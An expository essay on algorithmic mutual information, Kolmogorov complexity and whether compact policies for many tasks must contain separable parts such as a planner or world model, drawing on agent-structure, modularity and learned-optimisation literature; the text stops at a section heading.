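# Algorithmic mutual information and modular structure in policies for many tasks

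## The question and the mathematics it needs

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits saved by describing them together with one program instead of separately with two. This is relevant to agents because a compact program that does well on many tasks has to exploit whatever the solutions to those tasks have in common. Some researchers hope to show that such a program must therefore contain separate, reusable parts.

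A single short program that plays a hundred board games well cannot simply store the answers. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) recorded whether each position in Connect Four is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, and the resulting table took up 89.6 gigabytes even in a compact format. A search program working without the table needed 128 seconds to confirm that the first player wins by opening in the centre. The short program must therefore work out its moves, and someone who knows only that it is short and plays well could explain this in two ways. It may contain a planner, a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves, and apply it to the rules of each game. Or the hundred solutions may merely overlap in information, so that one program for all of them can be shorter than a hundred separate programs combined, even though no piece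 of the program is what they share.

Some game-playing systems clearly contain a separate planner because engineers built one in. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Murphy and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate the rules of each game into Python code, with functions for the legal moves, their effects and the end of the game. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planner that samples many continuations of a position, then used this code to choose moves. The same planner can play another game when given that game's code. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on data that include chess, Connect Four and Hex. The weights of such a network are not labelled by function, so skill at several games does not establish whether any part of it is a planner.

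### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like architecture

In a short 2019 post, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, meaning roughly a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that lead to the goal. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, traces the question within the theory of agents to this post. Garrabrant used these terms loosely, and the answer depends heavily on how one defines them. For example, a giant lookup table that behaves like an agent contains no search, but somebody may have had to run an agent-like search to fill it in.

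In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) wanted to show that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states very likely has an internal world model and a search process. Each would be a subsystem that interacts with the rest only through a narrow interface. Wentworth does not count theorems showing only that a system behaves as if it had these subsystems as answers to the question.

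The distinction matters for prediction because a system can act like an agent on the inputs already tried and do something else on the next one. *Behavior versus structure* argues that agent-like structure carries the behaviour over to new inputs. Dovetail sees value in either answer. If the implication holds, outside observers could bound how agentic a system is from its performance alone. If it fails, there can be systems that perform reliably across many environments without agent-like structure, which Dovetail would count as good news for safety.

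*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) tries to state this mathematically. Its working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model that updates as observations come in, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of values that picks among the outcomes. A policy is anything that maps past observations to a next action, whether or not it has these components. At each step the environment emits an observation, for simplicity a single bit, and the policy returns an action. The method is to run every policy in some class in every environment in a class of environments for t steps, give each policy π a score perf(π, t) for its performance across all of them, and discard the policies that score below a threshold r. The environments have to be varied because a policy that isn't an agent can do well in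 a narrow set of them. For example, a policy that just follows the left wall always gets out of mazes without loops.

Lookup tables survive this filter. For any policy that performs well there could be a table that lists every possible history of observations beside the action to take, and performance alone cannot tell the two apart. What gives the table away is its size, because the number of histories doubles with every step. For thirty steps of one-bit observations it needs about two billion rows. Altair therefore adds a cap n on description length:

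POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}

Altair keeps the length cap n at least as large as the length of some policy that really is an agent, so that the cap doesn't exclude every competent policy. If a good table can be compressed, its compressed version may be among the policies that remain, and then "the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy". Altair would like a theorem that gives a minimum degree of agent structure for every remaining policy, based on the running time, the shortfall from ideal performance and the length cap. Ideally the minimum would approach 1 as runs get longer and performance improves. Altair does not call this a conjecture yet, because most of the objects in it, including the degree of agent structure, are undefined.

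The quoted step is the inference to examine, and it combines two claims. The first is that a policy much shorter than its table must exploit regularities in the table, which is nearly true by definition. The second is that the regularity appears inside the policy as an identifiable part, such as a planner that serves every task. The policy's length alone does not establish the second claim, because length is a single number for the whole program, and two programs of equal length can have quite different internal structures.

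Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculated how tight the length cap must be to rule out a lookup table. Suppose a program gives correct outputs on N test inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different strings. A table would have to represent 2N distinct entries, which take log(2N) bits each on average even under the best possible code (logarithms here are to base 2). For a thousand tests the total is about 21,900 bits. A shorter program that passes all the tests cannot be just a table, but it can still contain one, and many such hybrids exist. Harwood's example reduces its input modulo 10 and then looks up the square of the result in a ten-row table. This program is short and works on any number of inputs, even though part of it is a table.

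### Program length

A firmer account of compression needs a measure of length that does not depend on a particular compressor. The Kolmogorov complexity of a finite string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand ones in a row. A program can print this string with a loop, and besides the loop's fixed text it needs only the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The first million bits of π also have a short program, even though they look patternless. It consists of a fixed routine for computing π and about 20 bits that specify where to stop.

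The choice of programming language changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. Putting a Java compiler, written in LISP, in front of a Java program turns it into a LISP program, and the compiler has a fixed length. The constant may be large, so it means little to say that one particular string has a complexity of exactly 312 bits. The theory is about long strings, and the constant is small compared with their length.

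Most strings have no short program, as a counting argument shows. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1 strings of fewer than m bits, so there are fewer than 2^m programs of that length, and each prints at most one string. Setting m = n − k shows that fewer than one in 2^k of the strings of length n have a program more than k bits shorter than the string. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits. A string that cannot be shortened appreciably is called incompressible, or random. In *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, Shen (2015) asks why one should not buy a program advertised as compressing every sufficiently long file to at most 90% of its size.

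The counting argument also applies to policies. There are 2^1,000,000 tables that assign a one-bit action to each of a million histories, and fewer than 2^1,001 of them have a program of 1,000 bits or less. Altair's cap on length therefore excludes almost all policies. Any policy that passes it is highly atypical, though we can't tell from the count in what way.

### Shared information

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Shen gives the example of sending x to a friend. If the friend already has a file y that resembles x, the sender needs to transmit only the difference. When x is y written backwards, K(x|y) is a small constant, however complex y is. If y is unrelated to x, K(x|y) is about K(x).

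The joint complexity K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings so that one can tell where the first ends and the second begins. An obvious way to print both is to put the shortest program for x before the shortest program for y, but then the end of the first program has to be marked. Shen does this by stating the first program's length at the start, with every bit doubled, followed by the pair 01. The length of a 1,000-bit program takes 10 bits to write, so the marking adds 22 bits. This kind of overhead grows like the logarithm of the lengths involved, and it is one source of the O(log n) error terms in most laws in this field.

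The most important of these laws is the chain rule:

K(x,y) = K(y) + K(x|y) + O(log n)

The left side is no larger than the right, because one can describe y and then describe x with the help of y. The converse is more surprising, because a joint description might conceivably be shorter than every description that goes in two steps. Shen's proof rules this out by counting. Let a be the joint complexity of the pair. There are only about 2^a pairs of complexity at most a, and a computer can list them one after another. Suppose that y occurs in about 2^b of them. Given y, b bits are enough to specify x by its position among the partners of y. At most about 2^(a−b) strings can have that many partners each, so a − b bits are enough to specify y by its position among such strings. The two positions together take b + (a − b) = a bits, and the overhead is the number of bits needed to state a and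 b.

Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin first proved the rule in this form, according to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004), an earlier survey by Grünwald and Vitányi. The logarithmic error cannot be removed when the free input is y itself. It shrinks to a constant if the input is instead the shortest program for y, which carries slightly more information than y does.

Algorithmic mutual information compares the separate descriptions with the joint one:

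I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) glosses it as the number of bits of description that two strings can share when one describes them jointly. Some small cases show how it behaves. Let a, b, c and d be unrelated random strings of 500 bits each, and write ab for a followed by b. Ignoring the error terms:

| x | y | K(x) | K(y) | K(x,y) | I(x:y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
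| ab | ab written backwards | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ab | bc | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| ab | cd | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| a | ab | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

By the chain rule, I(x:y) also equals both K(x) − K(x|y), the number of bits that y saves in describing x, and K(y) − K(y|x), the number of bits that x saves in describing y. These savings are equal even when one string determines more of the other. If x is a and y is ab, each saves 500 bits in describing the other, although y determines x completely and x leaves half of y unknown.

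The 500 bits that ab and bc share are a string, b, which one can cut out of either. The definition of I(x:y) doesn't require such a string to exist. It subtracts one length from the sum of two others, which gives an amount of shared information but doesn't identify an object that contains it. The logarithmic terms also limit how precisely one can measure shared information. For strings of a million bits the logarithm is about 20, so an overlap of a few dozen bits may be an artifact of these terms, while an overlap of several thousand is not.

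### What nobody can compute

No program computes K(x) for every x. Suppose one did. Then another program could take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first whose complexity is at least m. This program consists of a fixed text plus m, and m takes at most about 2 log m bits to write in a form that marks its own end. For large m, the program is therefore far shorter than m bits, so the string it prints has a description shorter than its complexity, a contradiction. The argument is a formal version of the Berry paradox about the smallest number that one cannot define in a given number of words.

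One can approach K(x) from above by running all short programs in parallel and recording the shortest that has printed x so far. This estimate eventually reaches the true value, but nothing indicates when it has. Proof is also limited, because every sound formal theory has a constant beyond which it cannot prove any statement of the form "K(x) is greater than n". Shen puts this constant at no more than roughly 100,000 for the natural choices. The complexity of a million coin tosses almost certainly exceeds that, but the theory cannot prove it.

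A short program for a policy shows that the policy is simple, but there is no general way to show that the program is the shortest. In practice, researchers estimate K by the size of the output from an ordinary file compressor. This is less reliable for mutual information than for complexity. A compressor can only overestimate K, but I(x:y) is a difference between complexities, so overestimating them can make the result too high or too low.

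### Entropy

Claude Shannon's older theory assigns information to random sources instead of individual strings. The entropy of a random variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). Under the best code, the average length of a message reporting the value of X is within one bit of H(X). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Shannon's mutual information is I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), which is the formula for algorithmic mutual information with H in place of K. If X is a fair coin flip and Y matches it nine times in ten, their mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

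Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ for single objects. A source with only two possible messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, though each message may be a very complex string. But if a program of moderate length can compute the probabilities, the expected complexity of the output is close to the entropy of the source, and the expected algorithmic mutual information is close to the Shannon mutual information. Entropies and Kolmogorov complexities also satisfy the same linear inequalities, up to logarithmic terms for the complexities, so one can often work out an example with a few random variables and carry it over to strings.

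### Policies as strings

These laws are about finite strings, so applying them to a policy requires writing it as a string. If the horizon (the number of steps) is fixed and there are finitely many possible observations and actions, the policy is a finite table, and listing its actions in a standard order of histories gives a string. Its behaviour on a single task gives a shorter string, the task solution. The choice of order hardly matters, because a fixed program can convert one order into another, so the complexity changes by at most a constant.

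With a fixed horizon, a large enough table can always match the best policy, so we can't see what happens when the table runs out. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* instead lets the environments grow without end. Its policies are finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of internal states. A lookup table eventually meets histories it has no entry for and falls back on a default action. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action, its automaton must contain at least two distinct cycles. This result infers real structure from behaviour, though by the post's own account that structure is a long way from an agent.

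Complexity also does not depend on running time, so a program that needs a century to choose a move counts the same as a fast one of the same length. The most serious loss for this question is that the string records only which action the policy takes after each history. A program with a separate planner and a program that mixes planning with everything else may print the same table, in which case both are represented by the same string, with a single value of K. It therefore makes sense to speak of parts only for a particular program, such as the shortest one, or for all programs under a given length.

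## What counts as a separable part of a policy

In a particular program for a policy, a module is roughly a part that affects the rest of the system only through a limited interface and that one can describe, change or reuse on its own. Researchers have made this definition precise in several ways, by looking at what crosses a part's boundary, how densely its elements connect to each other, what the system can no longer do without it, or how much information it shares with other parts. A program can be modular in one of these senses but not in another.

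Three programs show the differences. The first is a lookup table. The second is a textbook planner with a separate model, like the tree search and game code in Murphy and colleagues' system. The third is an algorithm by Alex Flint that reaches the same plan as such a planner without ever storing a model of the world.

### Interfaces and Markov blankets

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth defines a search process by its input and output. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. It need not list the possible actions and evaluate each one, which Wentworth would call brute-force search. The search process is a separate part because only the problem or goal and the plan pass between it and the rest of the system. In Wentworth's terms, they form a Markov blanket around it.

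A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from everything else. Let A be the variables inside the part, R the variables outside it, and B the variables at the boundary. B is a Markov blanket for A if, for anyone who already knows B, R carries no further information about A:

P(A | B, R) = P(A | B)

Wentworth's example in *The Telephone Theorem* is a box that someone closes and later reopens. While it is closed, the inside can interact with the outside only through the walls. The condition is statistical, so it tolerates noise. A cosmic ray may flip a bit in a brain's world model, but Wentworth does not count this as a breach because the flip gives the brain no information about the outside world.

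One reader suspected that the idea was trivial, because any line across a causal graph makes the two sides independent given whatever crosses the line. Wentworth's reply, in *Is every line you can draw through the causal model a Markov blanket?*, largely accepts this. The substantive claim is that one has a complete list of the channels between the two sides. A blanket alone does not make a module, because a line through the middle of a tangled program also has a complete list of crossings, though a very long one. A module is distinguished mainly by its narrow interface, and Wentworth does not specify how narrow it must be.

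A blanket also depends on the choice of variables. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, criticise theories of life and mind that treat blankets as the physical boundaries of organisms. In statistics a blanket is a property of nodes in a model, and they argue that treating it as a boundary in the world requires further assumptions. In a policy, too, whether a planner has a narrow blanket may depend on whether the variables are lines of code, single neurons or patterns across many neurons.

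Wentworth is less sure about the interface of the world model. Observations go in and probably update it. The search process should be able to query it, but Wentworth calls the form of these queries "a wide-open question". The goal probably contains pointers into the model, since a goal can concern things that the agent represents but does not observe directly. If the search process queries the model while it works, the queries and their answers cross its boundary along with the problem and the plan.

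The textbook planner fits this definition well. Its tree search may call the game code thousands of times for each move, but only through a few functions. The lookup table has no search process in this sense, because it doesn't take in a goal and return a plan. But a table inside a program that listed a plan for every problem would have the same interface as a search process, so a limit on size is still needed to distinguish a search from a stored list of its results.

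Wentworth does not credit proofs of behavioural equivalence, which rules out two well-known kinds of result. Coherence theorems show that an agent with sufficiently consistent choices acts as if it maximised expected utility. The Good Regulator theorem, from cybernetics, connects successful control of a system with having a model of it. Both concern the function from inputs to outputs, and infinitely many algorithms can compute any computable function. *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps. A theorem about the function holds for all of its algorithms, including the lookup table, so it cannot locate a boundary inside any of them. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* makes the same distinction for utility maximisers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes them only by their choices, while Dovetail means an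 algorithm that maximises utility by construction.

### Clusters of connections

One definition of a module, from graph theory, uses only a network's connections. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, call a network structurally modular to the degree that its elements form groups with much denser connections within groups than between them. They distinguish this from functional modularity, the degree to which the groups do different jobs, and they built a small network to test whether structural modularity produces functional modularity.

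The network had two groups of 25 neurons, and each group received an image of a different handwritten digit. To solve the task, each group had to recognise its own digit and learn whether the other group's digit was odd or even, which is roughly one bit of information. Béna and Goodman varied how many of the possible connections between the groups were present. With about a tenth of them present, the network's wiring scored as very modular on the standard measure, but the groups specialised only weakly in their own digits. Specialisation rose sharply only when the groups were almost completely disconnected.

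Wiring can also suggest more structure than a policy has. A computer can store a lookup table as a tree that branches on each observation in turn. All the histories that begin with 0 are then on one side of the tree, connected to those that begin with 1 by a single branching point, and each side divides again in the same way. The table therefore consists of clusters within clusters, although each cluster is only a list of actions. In the textbook planner, the clusters do match the functions, because the tree-search routines mostly call each other, and so do the game-code routines.

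### Removing a part

Neuroscientists look for what a system loses when a part is damaged. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes the field's gold standard as double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. A dissociation in only one direction would be weaker evidence, because the spared ability might just be easier. Béna and Goodman point out that even double dissociations can mislead about causes when they rest on single lesions.

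Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, apply this idea to the individual weights of a trained network. They work with weights because a neuron may only pass signals along, so two computations can share it while using different weights. They freeze the network and train a mask that either keeps or deletes each weight. The training rewards performance on one subtask and penalises every weight kept. The surviving weights are the module for that subtask. Inverting the mask deletes these weights, which shows whether the network can do its other tasks without them.

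Csordás and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often expect together. A network specialises if it uses different modules for different functions, and it reuses a module if the same one serves wherever the same function is needed. To test for reuse, they trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, modulo 100, with different input and output neurons for each pair. One network was an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and could have used one adder for both pairs. When they deleted the weights it needed for the first pair, its accuracy fell to 2% on that pair but stayed at 100% on the other, so it had learned addition separately for each pair. Finding separable parts is therefore not evidence that tasks share a part, even when they require the same operation.

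The result of a removal test depends on whether one removes single neurons or combinations of them. Suppose a network has to keep track of two quantities, u and v, and its two neurons hold (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Deleting either neuron damages both quantities. But u is the sum of the two neurons divided by √2, so removing that combination erases u and leaves v intact. Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, the functions occupy different neurons. At the next, they can be separated by rotating the space of activations, as with u and v. The loosest level also allows linear maps that stretch and skew the space, within a bound. In one kind of recurrent network trained on eleven cognitive tasks, deleting neurons did not dissociate two tasks with nothing in common, but deleting subspaces did. Looser levels offer more ways to find a separation by chance,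 so Saha and colleagues test each separation on data they did not use to find it.

A lookup table does extremely well on removal. If the first observation identifies the game, one can delete all the rows for chess without changing any move in Connect Four, and vice versa. Deleting either the tree search or the chess code ends the textbook planner's chess play, so one has to test narrower abilities to show a dissociation. The program can still predict the result of a chess move without the tree search, and it can still plan in Connect Four without the chess code.

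### Parts that share no information

Algorithmic information can define separable parts without reference to wiring or abilities. Two parts, written as strings f and g (their source code, for example), are independent if their algorithmic mutual information I(f:g) is zero up to a constant, so that knowing one does not help to compress the other. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, assume this kind of independence for the mechanisms in a causal graph. If two mechanisms follow the same complex rule, Janzing and Schölkopf infer a further causal link that explains the similarity, such as one engineer having designed both.

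A part of a policy can be removable without being independent of the other parts. Suppose a program contains two copies of an incompressible 5,000-bit subroutine, one for each of two games. Deleting one copy doesn't harm performance on the other game, but the two copies share all 5,000 bits of information.

*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition to systems that learn. In the paper's example, one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burrito. If customers fall ill from the meat, their complaints should change only what the second cook does. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has the same problem of assigning credit and blame to individual decisions.

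Chang and colleagues split a policy into one function per action. In each state, every function makes a bid for its own action, and a fixed rule selects an action from the bids. A bid may be a probability or a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward from taking the action. After a run, the learning algorithm computes corrections δ₁, …, δ_T for the decisions in it. Let x be the record of the run and f the functions as they stood. Credit assignment is modular if the corrections share no algorithmic information beyond what x and f already contain:

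I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0, up to a constant

No one can compute this quantity, so Chang and colleagues replace it with a test on the learning algorithm's causal graph, which they call the modularity criterion. An algorithm passes if x and f block every path of dependence between the corrections, a condition known as d-separation. It fails if two corrections depend on the same hidden intermediate quantity. The test is equivalent to the original condition if the graph is faithful, meaning that no independence arises by coincidence. Programmers know the causal graph of an algorithm they wrote, so they can apply the test before training.

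Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, all fail the criterion. The probabilities must sum to one, so the same normalising sum enters every correction. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, because the decisions share the same total reward. Single-step temporal-difference methods compare a bid only with the immediate reward and the best bid in the next state. They meet the criterion as long as no two states in the run lead to the same next state. For the functions to stay independent through an update, they must also start independent, which rules out networks that share weights between actions.

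In one experiment, an agent that had learned a sequence of three decisions had to change only the last. A method that met these conditions adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Giving PPO a separate network for each action helped, but it remained slower. Because the learning signals were still coupled, its first two decisions, which had been right, got worse and had to recover.

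The criterion applies only to the learning signals within one update, so a policy can meet it and still end up with dependent parts. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the functions become dependent over many updates, and they expect this of parts that learn to work together. For example, a table of Q-values with one column per action counts as modular under a suitable single-step method, because the columns share no parameters. After training on Connect Four, however, every column reflects the same rules of the game. The parts of a finished textbook planner are closer to independent. Someone can write the tree search without knowing which game it will play, and it then shares little with the game code beyond the names and formats of the functions it calls.

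### Flint's construction

In a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Flint starts from an agent that first forms a world model and then searches for a plan, with some kind of gradient descent for both. Flint then constructs another agent that should reach the same plan without forming a world model explicitly. It starts with an arbitrary plan and repeats three steps:

1. Sample N world models.
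2. Evaluate the modelling objective for each one, which gives it a weight w according to how well it accounts for the observations.
3. For each model, take a gradient step that improves the plan in the world it describes, scaled by its weight.

If V(p, m) is the value of plan p in the world that model m describes, and η is a small step size, one round changes the plan as follows:

p ← p + η Σ w(mᵢ) ∇V(p, mᵢ)

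The sampled models are then no longer needed, and the next round draws new ones. Suppose a treasure lies at position 0 or position 10, the evidence gives these weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a plan is a position to dig. The value of a plan falls with the square of its distance from the treasure. An ordinary planner would store the two probabilities and compute the best position, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Flint's algorithm might start at 5. If it samples both models and η is 0.1, the first model moves the plan by −0.9 and the second by +0.1, which brings it to 4.2. Further rounds bring it closer to 1.

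On average, each step points the same way as a step computed from the full weighted distribution over models. Based on the standard convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent, Flint therefore expects the algorithm to converge to the same plan. But the algorithm never stores a current best model or a distribution over models. Someone with only the machine code might find it very hard to tell which part was modelling and which was planning, and would never find a model of the agent's overall beliefs in the memory.

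Flint concedes that the construction generally needs more computation. If one model in a million fits the observations and each round samples a hundred, a useful model turns up about once in ten thousand rounds, whereas an ordinary agent could find a good model once and keep it. Flint later claims that for every nicely separated agent there is an "equally-good" one that is not, so the best agents cannot all be separated. This follows only if running time is ignored. Flint's first comment leaves open whether the most efficient version would have to separate modelling and planning.

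A commenter called Q Home doubted that the separation between modelling and planning had gone, because finding the best models still seemed to require modelling independently of planning. Q Home added that the agent might store a pointer to those models even if it did not store the models themselves. The algorithm as Flint wrote it needs no such pointer, since it can discard the weights after each round. The first objection is stronger, because step 2 is a modelling routine with a narrow interface that takes a candidate model and the observations and returns a weight. Flint suspected that one could entangle modelling and planning further, but did not show how.

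The definitions lead to different conclusions here because some apply to the code and others to what the program stores. The program has no world model in Wentworth's sense, which is a data structure that takes in observations and answers queries. The code is still quite modular. Its scoring and planning routines form separate clusters in the graph of which routine calls which, though a compiler could merge them. Each routine also works without the other. If the scores are replaced with equal weights, the plan in the treasure example settles at 5 instead of 1, but the program can still improve a plan for any given model. If the planning step is removed, the program can still rank models. The two routines also don't need to share much information. The criterion of Chang and colleagues does not directly apply here, because all the gradient steps change a single plan and there are no separate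 decision functions to keep independent.

The construction therefore shows that a system can plan well without a stored world model. It does not show that modelling and planning can be completely inseparable, and it does not refute Wentworth's conjecture, which is about what is very likely among systems that steer the world robustly. Flint asked whether a single system without a world model or planning would disprove the conjecture. Wentworth answered that it could in principle, but that it might instead reveal a condition missing from the problem statement.

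### Degrees of agent structure

Altair's group does not require the parts of an agent to be sharply defined. *Agent*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, adds a boundary and input and output channels to the three components in Altair's working hypothesis. The boundary may be fuzzy, and an agent's world model may be "mixed up with its planning strategy". The aim is to define each component so that one can tell when a system has a positive degree of agent structure. Often the easiest way is to define an ideal agent first and then measure how far other systems are from it. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, the ideal agent has the maximum degree of agent structure, and a lookup table perhaps has none.

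Another of Flint's examples suggests why a scale might be useful. A computer sends out simple robots every day, picks those that collected the most of some resource, and builds more like them. The process optimises, but its world model and planner, if it has any, are spread across the computer, the robots and their surroundings. The computer could also use video from the robots to train a predictor of how a new robot design would perform, and search for designs that the predictor rates highly. The predictor would then be a clear world model and the search a clear planner. Many systems could fall between these two, and a strict definition would have to draw a line somewhere among them.

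The scale still lacks a measure of distance. If distance depended only on behaviour, Flint's algorithm would be no further from the ideal agent than the ordinary planner that reaches the same plan, but the two could be far apart if distance depended on what the program stores.

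## What a short program for many tasks guarantees

The main argument for expecting a trained policy to have separate, reusable parts is about compression. Training favours compact policies, varied tasks call for general ones, and the most compact way to be general seems to be to use one planner for every task. If the policy is short enough, its solutions to different tasks must share information. That is weaker than showing that the policy has separate, reusable parts, and even this weaker conclusion fails in several common cases.

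### The compression argument for reuse

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when a trained model will itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. One reason they give to expect this is that some tasks need a very complex policy, but training generally favours simple ones, so it should favour policies that are highly compressed. A search is highly compressed because the model has to encode only how to look for good actions, not the actions themselves.

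Their example is a model trained on a single long maze. Listing every turn takes many bits and a general path-finding algorithm takes fairly few, so strong enough pressure for short descriptions might produce a model that can solve any maze. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but tree search guided by heuristics plays all three well. A classifier that has to learn random noise, by contrast, has no structure to exploit.

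A toy model in the same paper shows why variety matters. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend on an environment with N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Whatever training spends on tuning actions directly is split N ways, but a learned search that contributes x bits does so in every instance. If that search costs f(x) bits to build, each instance receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

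Suppose P is 10,000 bits, and a search that contributes 50 bits to each instance uses 2,000 of them. Including the search lowers the number of bits each instance receives from 1,000 to 850 when there are ten instances, but raises it from 10 to 58 when there are a thousand.

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, extended the compression argument to reusable parts. It has four premises:

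1. Training selects for compactness as well as reward. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it fills a larger volume of parameter space and training is more likely to find it.
2. If the training problems vary widely, a policy must be general to do well.
3. A compact policy achieves this with a few general pieces where possible, instead of many specialised ones.
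4. Search is recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a search that accepts any start and destination can do both with the same code.

Wentworth concludes that there is a relatively high chance of finding "a reusable general-purpose search module" in such systems, if the architecture is expressive enough and the environment varies enough. Hubinger and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion. They treat the whole network as the optimiser and warn against reading the optimiser as a subsystem inside it.

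In the comments on Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov disputed the premise about compactness, arguing that gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favours weights with a small sum of squares, not a short description. Vendrov added that if most parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice Vendrov saw a factor of about 2 before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the directions in parameter space free would already be a lot. A free direction may also involve many parameters at once, in which case no single parameter can be deleted. Bushnaq had unfinished mathematics relating the volume around a solution to the number and size of the network's independent features, which would make volume a measure of complexity, though perhaps not of Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger and colleagues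 were also cautious, and found it more plausible that the shortest source code for a task would be an optimiser than that realistic training would select one.

Even if training found the shortest program that does well on every task, the premise about pieces would still be a problem. It compares policies made of a few general pieces with policies made of many specialised ones, and leaves out short programs that don't divide into pieces.

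### The total saving

What does follow is an inequality. Suppose a policy of length L produces the solution to task i when it receives the number i. A short loop can run the policy on every number from 1 to n and print the solutions s₁, …, sₙ in order. The loop consists of a fixed text and the number n, so

K(s₁, …, sₙ) ≤ L + O(log n)

The total saving is the sum of the separate complexities minus this joint complexity. Therefore

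total saving ≥ K(s₁) + … + K(sₙ) − L − O(log n)

If ten solutions are 1,000 bits each and the policy is 4,000 bits, the saving is at least 10 × 1,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 bits, apart from the error term. It cannot be much more than 9,000 bits, because the whole list is at least as complex as any one solution on it.

*Counting dependent and independent strings* (Zimand, 2010) calls a list of strings mutually α-independent if describing them together, in any order, takes at most α fewer bits than describing them separately. The ten solutions cannot be mutually α-independent for any α well below 6,000. By the chain rule, the joint complexity is also the sum of what each solution adds to the ones before it. In any order, each solution therefore adds only 400 bits on average, compared with the 1,000 bits it would take on its own.

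L has to include everything the policy receives apart from the task number. Consider a 500-bit maze solver and ten mazes drawn independently at random, each with a correct path of 1,000 bits. The solver can't print the paths without reading the mazes. The ten paths are nearly unrelated strings, so their total saving is close to zero even though one program finds them all. A saving appears only if every complexity is conditional on the mazes. Each path then has a complexity of at most 500 bits, and if all ten reach that limit, the total saving is 5,000 − 500 = 4,500 bits. The same choice of whether to condition on the input arises for a program that reads the rules of each game before playing it.

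### A saving that no pair shows

A total saving can occur even when no two of the solutions have anything in common. Suppose three tasks each require 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The correct answers to the first two are unrelated random strings a and b. The correct answers to the third are their bitwise sum a ⊕ b, which has a 1 (yes) exactly where a and b differ. For example, 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110.

Any two of these strings determine the third, so all three together are no more complex than any two of them. Ignoring the error terms:

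| Solutions | Separate complexities | Joint complexity | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| a and a ⊕ b | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| b and a ⊕ b | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| all three | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Knowing a gives no information about a ⊕ b, because b is random and flips each bit of a with probability 1/2. The 1,000-bit saving appears only when all three solutions are considered together.

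The ten solutions and the 4,000-bit policy can behave in the same way. Four unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits each have fifteen different bitwise sums, counting each string by itself. Any ten of these sums are enough to recover all four strings, so the ten have a joint complexity of 4,000 bits and a total saving of 6,000 bits, even though any two of them are independent.

With enough tasks, some pair must overlap. Zimand proved that, for large enough n, a set of n-bit strings in which no string contains more than α bits of information about another has fewer than 2n³ · 2^α members. For strings of 1,000 bits and an α of 100, this limit is about 2.5 × 10³⁹, which is too high to guarantee that any pair in a realistic number of tasks overlaps by more than 100 bits. Zimand also showed that the limit cannot be lowered by more than a factor polynomial in n.

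### Solutions that are already simple

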